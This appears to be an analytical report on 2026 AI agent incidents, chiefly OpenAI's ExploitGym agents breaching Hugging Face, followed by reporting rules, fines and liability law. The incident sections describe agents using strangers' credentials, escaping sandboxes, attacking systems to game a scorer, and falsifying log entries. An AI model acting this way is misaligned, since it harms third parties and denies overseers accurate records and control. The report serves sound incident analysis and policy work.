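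| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no stop |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
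| 5 July | The package service had crashed under the agents' activity. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

The on-call staff on 27 June probably had the best chance to prevent the breach, since they knew which run was responsible and what its agents were doing. Their advice was wrong but understandable. Agents that scan a network during a hacking test appear to be doing their job, so a responder can learn little from the usual signs of an attack. A written trigger would have helped, such as a rule that any run stops if its agents contact agents in other runs. OpenAI is now developing such triggers.

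The warning also did not reach the people with the most authority. Responders found a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or its significance. The cyber tests therefore resumed before these leaders knew about the board.

The restart also came too early. OpenAI had blocked only the route the agents had used, much as Knight Capital had repaired only the system that failed in 2011. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, through a different weakness in the same service.

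### The breach and its discovery

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

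Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its forensic reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including earlier steps on other companies' systems. On 11 July alone the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody combined them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually connected them. The security team cut off network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained data.

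The responders then had trouble diagnosing the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days. An intervention protocol should therefore name the tools that responders will use for diagnosis, and those tools should be tested on realistic attack data beforehand.

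Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking the company's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also gained administrator access to a group of servers. An automatic pause at the first alert would have prevented much of this, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, where the break-in had ended six days earlier.

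When OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials they had found, OpenAI did not yet know that the two incidents were connected. The responders learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials after its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

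Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026) cites a competing account from Reuters' sources, who said that OpenAI's security teams made the connection when they read Hugging Face's post on 16 July. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. If the sources were right, OpenAI knew four days earlier than it says, and the tests ran for three more days.

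The date of the first crossing is also open to argument. On 13 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents in another workload used such tokens to write to Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that activity to the July breach. If the red line is that agents must not use a stranger's credentials, they had crossed it by 13 May, and OpenAI took 68 days rather than 9 to trace the July breach to its own agents.

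### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, with agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task. They did not rely on it because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. As the investigators understand it, the agents attacked another company to get around a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

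Many of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so someone could have removed part of the cause by checking the tasks beforehand.

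### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the model family by 23 July, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more copy. Responders need an inventory of running copies before an incident so that they can shut down all of them.

In response, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment, restricted network access and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The response also included its 30-minute rule and the pauses that followed. OpenAI is also specifying who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which would have mattered because the attack took place mostly over a weekend.

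OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the comparison already knowing what to look for. Even a timely alert would not have guaranteed that anyone stopped the agents, since people received the June alert and let that run continue.

### The other incidents

Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. The company found the breaches when it reviewed past runs in July, and disclosed them on 30 July. Nobody at Anthropic had acted on them before the review, and drilling the stop mechanism would not have helped, because no alarm had been raised.

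An incident in a May test of Google's Gemini became public only in September. An agent accessed Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, and nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. After that long, a government may no longer have the logs it needs to establish what happened.

OpenAI did much better on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet and staff stopped the run the same day. The monitors that flagged the incident tracked the model's actions, whereas the July alert came from a security tool that detected unusual account activity.

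The most recent case occurred outside a developer's tests. WorkOS, a company that supplies login and other services to software firms, found on 30 October that somebody was retrieving records in bulk from an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the unauthorised access began on 25 October, and that WorkOS closed public access to the tool after tracing the problem. The company disclosed the incident on 2 November. By 6 November a security researcher had come forward to say that an agent they were testing had left its isolated environment. The agent used ARTEX, an AI framework for testing computer security.

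A WorkOS employee noticed the unusual load after the bulk download had finished, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). The data included customers' names, email addresses, telephone numbers and sales conversations.

The table gives the dates for each case, with the time since the first crossing in brackets. For Hugging Face, that time runs from the break-in on 11 July.

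| Case | Crossing | Detection | Stop | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face: 13 July at the latest (2 days). By OpenAI: alert on 19 July (8 days), link made on 20 July (9 days) | By Hugging Face: 13 July (2 days). By OpenAI: 19 July (8 days) | 20 July (9 days) | By Hugging Face: 16 July (5 days). By OpenAI: 21 July (10 days) |
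| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | July (about 3 months) | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July (3 to 4 months) |
| Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September (3 to 5 months) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | 10 September (84 days) | Unknown |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | 20 September (within 15 minutes) | 20 September (same day) | Unknown | By 25 September (5 days at most) |
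| WorkOS | 25 October | By WorkOS: 30 October (5 days). By the researcher: unknown | 30 October (5 days) | By 6 November (12 days at most) | 2 November (8 days) |

In the two cases where the victim's own timeline is public, Hugging Face and WorkOS, the victim noticed before the operator of the agents came forward. The operator should have come forward first, because it knows that an agent is running, has its logs and can stop it at the source, while the victim sees only an intruder and has to guess.

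### Who held which duty

OpenAI developed the models, ran the test and hosted the environment, so under the principle of control it had most of the duty to prevent the breach. OpenAI has described its models as operating under reduced safeguards and taking actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That description is accurate but focuses on the models, whereas people reduced the safeguards, set the impossible tasks and resumed the tests on 7 July.

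Other companies had smaller roles. Agents used an application on Modal, a cloud computing service, as a base for the attack. In a statement to Reuters that Willison quotes, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. OpenAI's report gives the same account. JFrog, which makes the package service, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the fixes.

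Hugging Face accepted that weaknesses in its own systems had helped the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The agents' access to Hugging Face's systems was still unauthorised.

The duties are harder to separate when a developer hires a contractor to run its tests. Irregular, a security company, tests AI models for developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that both were involved in other incidents, which OpenAI said were separate from the Hugging Face breach. In an outsourced test, the contractor usually sets up the environment and is best placed to notice an agent leaving it. The developer can withdraw the model and may be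 able to read its logs. If a third company hosts the environment, it can cut the connection but may not know that a test is running.

Each party could reasonably expect another to be watching. The contract should therefore name the people who watch the run, the person authorized to stop it and the person who phones the victim, and should require the contractor to hand over its logs. Raftari's four roles would cover most of this, as long as the developer's program owner cannot overrule the contractor's security lead.

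The WorkOS researcher had all of these duties alone. The researcher says the agent contacted the company by accident, and that the data was never shared and has since been deleted. WorkOS and an outside forensic firm checked the researcher's technical evidence and confirmed that the tool was responsible. WorkOS also listed four weaknesses of its own that let the agent in. Neither WorkOS nor the researcher has published how the agent got out of its test environment, which is what other testers most need to know.

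### Engineering failures or loss of control

Some security specialists regard the Hugging Face breach as a familiar kind of failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the breach's lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating anything that runs code and limiting what each credential can do, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. noze points to three ordinary configuration mistakes at Hugging Face, at least one of them years old, that turned a small intrusion into a serious one. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who worked on the technical account of the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

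OpenAI's own tests, which it calls preliminary, give this view some support. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100.

Others see a loss of control. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The strongest evidence for a loss of control is in the agents' written reasoning, where some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information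 for the group.

Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts. Otherwise, the evidence investigators depend on is less reliable than OpenAI believes.

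The two views mostly disagree about what to fix. If these were engineering failures, a developer can close the gaps it finds and carry on. The restart on 7 July is evidence against relying on that alone, since the agents found another gap in less than a day. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. People could still stop the agents throughout July. The long delays came before anyone ordered a stop, while people either did not notice the problem or did not think a stop was necessary. OpenAI therefore kept control in the sense of being able to halt the system, but in May it had already lost control in the sense of keeping the system within limits that people had set.

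### What the cases cannot show

Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved. OpenAI voluntarily brought in outside investigators, which few companies have done, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, spent only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and they acknowledge a concern that harsh findings might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

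The investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's own response, so their findings can support the account of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, but not the account of what the on-call staff knew on 27 June or why they let the run continue. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation would need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the models.

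Companies also publish little about the average incident. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents, compiled 59 public cases from between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

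The true median is probably longer, because the list omits crossings that nobody noticed and incidents from the summer of 2026 that companies have not yet disclosed, which are by definition slow to be reported. Companies add incidents to the public record when they search their old logs, as Anthropic did in July, so a company that never searches appears to have had none.

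## Reporting duties, penalties and compensation after a crossing

A company's legal duty to report a crossing it finds in its logs depends mostly on whether somebody was hurt, because legislators have generally defined reportable incidents by the harm caused rather than the rule the system broke.

### Who must report what, and how fast

The table gives the rules as of early December 2026. The entry for Article 73 of the EU AI Act follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deadlines for general-purpose models come from the Code of Practice, as summarised in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The entry for California's SB 53 follows the statute as published by Counsel Stack, and the one for New York's RAISE Act follows Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

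| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Since 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
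| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk: the same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Since 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: "critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
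| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models: "critical safety incidents" | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours to a suitable authority for imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify them. The European Commission consulted on guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published a final version by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

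Article 55 matters more at present. The Act requires developers to report only "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadline in days. A developer that has not signed the Code must still report, but has more room to argue about how quickly.

The first report to the AI Office covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and the developer's response. Signatories send updates every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also follow media reports, research papers and incident databases to find incidents that nobody has reported to them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts that anyone can yet know whether this will hold in practice.

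Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Engineers at the software firm, for example, would have to notify the regulator before experimenting on the hospital's live agent to find the fault.

If regulators treat the agent as a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's medical device regulation covers the injury from the morphine overdose. That regulation allows 10 days to report a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. A single event can trigger several reporting deadlines. In *Four clocks, one incident*, Chatzitheodorou counts four possible EU notifications since the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began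 on 11 September 2026. She thinks the greater danger is that authorities will judge every later account against the first filing. The hospital and the firm should therefore use the first report to separate what they know from what they suspect.

American law may change again. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). New York's 72-hour deadline would presumably remain under that version.

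### Crossings that nobody has to report

If the hospital's agent releases an opioid order without approval but the dose is right and the patient is unharmed, no rule in the table requires a report.

The American laws have the highest thresholds for reporting. In the RAISE Act, most critical safety incidents involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 has nearly the same definition. The July breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under these laws only if the agents' false log entries met the test for deception.

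The Code of Practice probably covers the breach as a serious cybersecurity incident. The five-day reporting deadline depends on which event counts as the incident. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI says it linked its agents to the attack, the report was due by 25 July. If they ran from 26 May, when a team first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, it was due by 31 May, six weeks before the break-in.

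Experts at the December 2025 Athens Roundtable disagreed over whether reportable incidents should include near misses or only events that cause damage. The Future Society recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for the rest, because regulators would otherwise receive too many trivial reports. That is reasonable for ordinary malfunctions but poorly suited to red lines that prohibit a behaviour. For a line against self-copying, a harmless first crossing is the most useful warning regulators will get, and the company has good commercial reasons not to disclose it. Legislators could require companies to report every crossing of a short list of red lines, whether or not anyone was hurt. Keeping the list short would limit the number of reports.

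The public will learn little from the reports developers file. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries each year from 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028. Secrecy protects details that could help attackers, but outsiders will not know which developer reported late.

### Administrative fines

The AI Act sets maximum fines as either a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for a banned practice under Article 5, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other provider and deployer duties. For misleading a regulator, it is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.

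Suppose the software firm in the hospital example is a small company with a turnover of €40 million, the hospital is private and turns over €400 million, and the model company turns over €20 billion.

| Party | Maximum for breaching its ordinary duties | Maximum for a banned practice |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | €1.2 million (3%, the lower figure) | €2.8 million (7%, the lower figure) |
| Hospital | €15 million (because 3% is only €12 million) | €35 million (because 7% is only €28 million) |
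| Model company | €600 million (3%) | €1.4 billion (7%) |

For ordinary breaches, the hospital's maximum fine is more than twelve times the firm's, although the firm shipped the faulty update. The law ties maximum fines to size so that a fine hurts a large company without destroying a small one. Authorities set the fine according to the gravity of the breach, the party's responsibility, whether it acted deliberately or negligently, and whether it reported the breach itself. A fair authority would probably fine the firm close to its maximum and the hospital little or nothing.

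The ceilings also rise sharply as a company grows. A small enterprise with a turnover of €50 million faces at most €3.5 million for a banned practice. The 2026 amendments gave medium-sized companies the lower ceilings for ordinary breaches but not for banned practices, so a company with 300 employees and a turnover of €60 million faces up to €35 million, more than half its turnover. Such a fine is unlikely because the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

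American penalties are much smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. New York's original text allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The penalties mostly apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million, so even a $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. Knight Capital's $12 million penalty was also small, but Knight had already lost $460 million of its own money. When an AI agent breaks into another company, the victim bears the loss, so deterrence depends more on the fine.

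No authority appears to have announced a fine under the AI Act yet. Authorities have been able to penalise banned practices since August 2025, but in May 2026 the Commission still considered it too early to assess how the bans were working. By July only a few member states had officially notified it of their contact points for enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine model developers only since 2 August 2026, and most high-risk duties do not apply yet.

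### Product liability for software

Fines go to the state, so a victim who wants compensation needs a separate claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes that claim easier. Manufacturers have been liable for defective products without proof of carelessness since the 1985 directive, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to an agent installed earlier unless somebody substantially modifies it.

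Several changes matter for a system like the hospital's agent:

- A manufacturer generally cannot escape liability by showing that the product was sound when sold if a later software update, or the lack of one, caused the defect.
- Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.
- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
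- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm once the claimant shows that it is likely.

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover a company's losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in February 2025. People who sue for negligence must therefore rely on national rules, and The Future Society considers the burden of proof nearly insurmountable when harm results from several parties' decisions, none of them negligent alone. Contracts make this worse because confidentiality terms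 often prevent the developer and the deployer from seeing each other's data.

### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts have begun to apply ordinary liability law to AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

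A jury did apportion blame in a case about Tesla's Autopilot. In 2019 a driver using it in Florida reached for his dropped phone, and his car ran off the end of a road and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, which reduced Tesla's share of the compensation to about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal. As in Tempe, a distracted driver had failed to take over, but here the jury also considered what the company had sold and how it had promoted it.

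Employers and their suppliers have also faced claims over hiring software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal agency's claim that its recruitment software automatically rejected older applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a supplier of hiring software could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. That case and the suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict are still open.

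### Who pays for the morphine overdose

The hospital's patient could recover compensation on three bases. The table shows how each applies to the faulty update and to the variant in which the agent learned on its own to skip approvals.

| Basis | What the patient must show | After the faulty update | After the agent learned to skip approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody was careless and this caused the injury | The firm pays, because its release manager shipped a fault he knew about | The firm pays only if a careful company would have stopped the agent from changing the list |
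| Product liability | The agent was defective and this caused the injury | The firm pays. The model company may also be liable if the misreading counts as a defect | The firm very probably pays, since it sold an agent that could learn to skip a safety check |
| Strict liability for operating the system | The agent caused the injury | Whoever the statute names pays. If it names the operator, the hospital pays and can then claim from the firm | The same |

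A negligence claim works well in the first case only because a test report exists and a court can order the firm to produce it. If the release manager had never written down what he knew, the patient might lose. Under product liability, the patient need not prove what the manager knew but must still prove a defect. The model company would argue that an occasional misreading is not a defect when it warns customers to check every dose. If that argument failed, the patient could recover the whole sum from either company, which would matter if the firm were insolvent.

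Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless or the product was defective. It is best for the patient and closes the compensation part of the responsibility gap, but the hospital would pay first for an error it could not have prevented. The hospital could protect itself with a contract requiring the firm to reimburse it, though the firm could pay only as much as its assets and insurance cover.

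### Strict liability and compulsory insurance for dangerous systems

Many legal systems impose strict liability on unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Some scholars would treat the most dangerous AI systems in the same way, and The Future Society recommends considering it for serious incidents in which proving fault is impractical. One argument is that courts deciding fault judge only the precautions they can see, whereas a developer that is liable for all harm has a reason to take precautions that no court would think to require, and to postpone a release that no amount of care would make safe. Another argument is that whoever profits from a risky system should pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless.

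Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $200 million runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve that risk, saving society an expected $5 million a year (0.0005 × $10 billion). But the developer can lose only its $200 million, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by just $100,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard even under strict liability.

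Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. An insurer that covers $4 billion of harm would save $2 million a year in expected claims if the developer adopted the safeguard, and could cut the premium by the same amount, which would cover the cost of the safeguard. The insurer must be able to check the safeguard and estimate its effect, which is difficult when there are few past losses to learn from. The United States has a version of this system for nuclear power. Operators must hold about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a larger accident all operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to more than $15 billion. Liability is capped at that total unless Congress acts.

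Insurers may not want to cover AI liability. Some began to exclude generative AI from general liability policies in January 2026. If many customers use the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, a risk insurers find hard to spread. Legislators could create a public backstop, but taxpayers would then carry part of the risk.

Financial penalties may deter very little for the gravest red lines, as the OECD blog essay argued about an irreversible loss of control. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages earlier, after smaller incidents that came close to an uninsurable disaster. In the Hugging Face breach, the damages would then reflect the harm similar agents might have done to a hospital or a power grid, which would be hard to estimate without guessing.

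Strict liability could also deter too much, because a developer would pay for all the harm its product causes but does not receive all the benefits, such as the lives that a cheap diagnostic tool saves. Open models are the hardest case because their developers often earn nothing from a copy and cannot recall it. Strict liability for every later use could end open release. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. If the hospital's software firm built its agent on such a model, the firm, rather than the model's developer, would be liable for the model's defects. This works for ordinary faults but not for weapons, because whoever removes the safeguards probably has no assets to pay compensation. The case for holding the model's publisher liable is much stronger for weapons, provided that the misuse was foreseeable and the model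 made a real difference.

### Sanctions on individuals

Companies usually pay the fines and damages, and their shareholders bear the cost. None of the laws in the reporting table makes an executive personally liable for a missed report. Rules in other industries do hold individuals liable. Since 2002 American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. British banking rules make named senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

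A similar rule for AI would probably work best if it punished specific conduct within an executive's control, such as certifying a safeguard that the executive knew did not work, hiding a crossing, or overruling a stop without written reasons. Punishing executives whenever a crossing occurs would be simpler, but it would give them a strong motive not to search the logs for crossings. The law should also apply the sanction to whoever can actually stop the system, so that a junior employee does not become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little control over.

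Overseers need more protection. An overseer who deliberately ignores an alarm can deserve punishment, but an ordinary lapse often reflects how people respond to reliable machines. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who used AI to diagnose knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help. A hospital that disciplines a pharmacist for such an error blames her for a predictable effect of the system it bought. If she lacked the information, time or authority to intervene, any sanction should fall on whoever denied them to her.

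### A formal model of penalty clauses and oversight

Bauer's paper, dated September 2026, also asks whether contracts could guarantee human oversight. The penalty in its title is a sum that a supplier promises to pay a customer if the supplier's AI-assisted work fails, not a regulator's fine. In the model, the market for oversight fails when courts refuse to enforce promised sums far enough above the customer's actual loss. The paper does not show that heavy penalties weaken oversight.

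A customer cannot see whether a supplier really keeps people who can catch the AI's errors. A supplier that does can show it by promising a large payment after a failure, because the promise would be too costly for a supplier without such people. Let v be the customer's loss and θ the chance that the customer can prove the failure. A promised sum L covers the loss on average only if θL ≥ v. If courts enforce at most m times the loss, they will enforce a large enough promise only if m ≥ 1/θ. With a loss of €100,000 and θ = 0.6, the supplier has to promise about €167,000, so m must be at least 1.67. θ falls if the AI that checks the work makes the same errors as the AI that produced it.

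The enforceable multiple m then depends on the courts. Under a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts can enforce a sum above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that suppliers write the highest multiple the law might allow, 1 + λ. A court enforces it in full if it accepts human oversight as a legitimate interest, and otherwise awards only the loss. Most importantly, a court accepts the interest only in cases where such a promise could work at the multiple that the market currently expects. If F(m) is the share of those cases, the expected multiple becomes

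D(m) = 1 + λF(m).

An equilibrium is a value of m that this formula leaves unchanged. There is always one at m = 1, where F(1) = 0 because no promise works unless failures can be proved with certainty. For England, Bauer sets λ = 3 and finds two more equilibria, at 1.77 and 4. At m = 1.77, about 26% of promises work, so the formula gives 1 + 3 × 0.257 = 1.77. If expectations start above 1.77, they rise towards 4, but if they start below it, they fall to 1 and the market for guaranteed oversight disappears.

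A shortage of insurance can cause the collapse, because a supplier's promise to pay is worthless if it cannot afford to keep it. In the model, if for three periods suppliers can cover only 1.5 times the loss, the multiple falls to 1 and stays there after insurance returns. With random shocks added, recovery is possible but may take an extremely long time. Bauer applies this to the insurance exclusions of January 2026.

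The algebra is sound, but the behaviour of the courts is an assumption. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest, and judges seem unlikely to decide this by working out whether a whole class of promises could succeed in the market. If they accepted or rejected the interest for some other reason, the feedback that produces the collapse would disappear. Bauer chose the numbers from legal sources and earlier papers in the same series and did not estimate them from contracts. Software has verified that some of the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but this does not show that the assumptions are true.

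The paper's estimate of the damage from the collapse is also modest, at most the expense of redrafting, because parties can avoid the penalty rule by rewriting the payment as part of the main bargain. The model leaves out people like the hospital's patient, who suffers the harm but is not a party to the contract.

Bauer founded and runs the compliance advisory firm Aegis Compliance and Strategies, and publishes a handbook for practitioners based partly on this research. The paper declares both. A compliance adviser could gain business if companies came to believe they need contractual guarantees of oversight. This does not affect the algebra, and the code is public, but independent researchers should check the choice of numbers before anyone bases policy on them.

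### Official inquiries into developers

Until regulators impose fines or courts award damages, developers answer to outsiders mainly through official questioning. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a published finding or a penalty so far.

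A Senate committee can demand documents and testimony, and can embarrass a company, but it cannot fine one. The FTC can sue, or negotiate an order that binds a company for up to 20 years. It can usually fine a company only for breaking an existing rule or order, not for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so the most likely early result would be a settlement with conditions. The FTC is also in an awkward position because in July it proposed a policy under which federal law would override some state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

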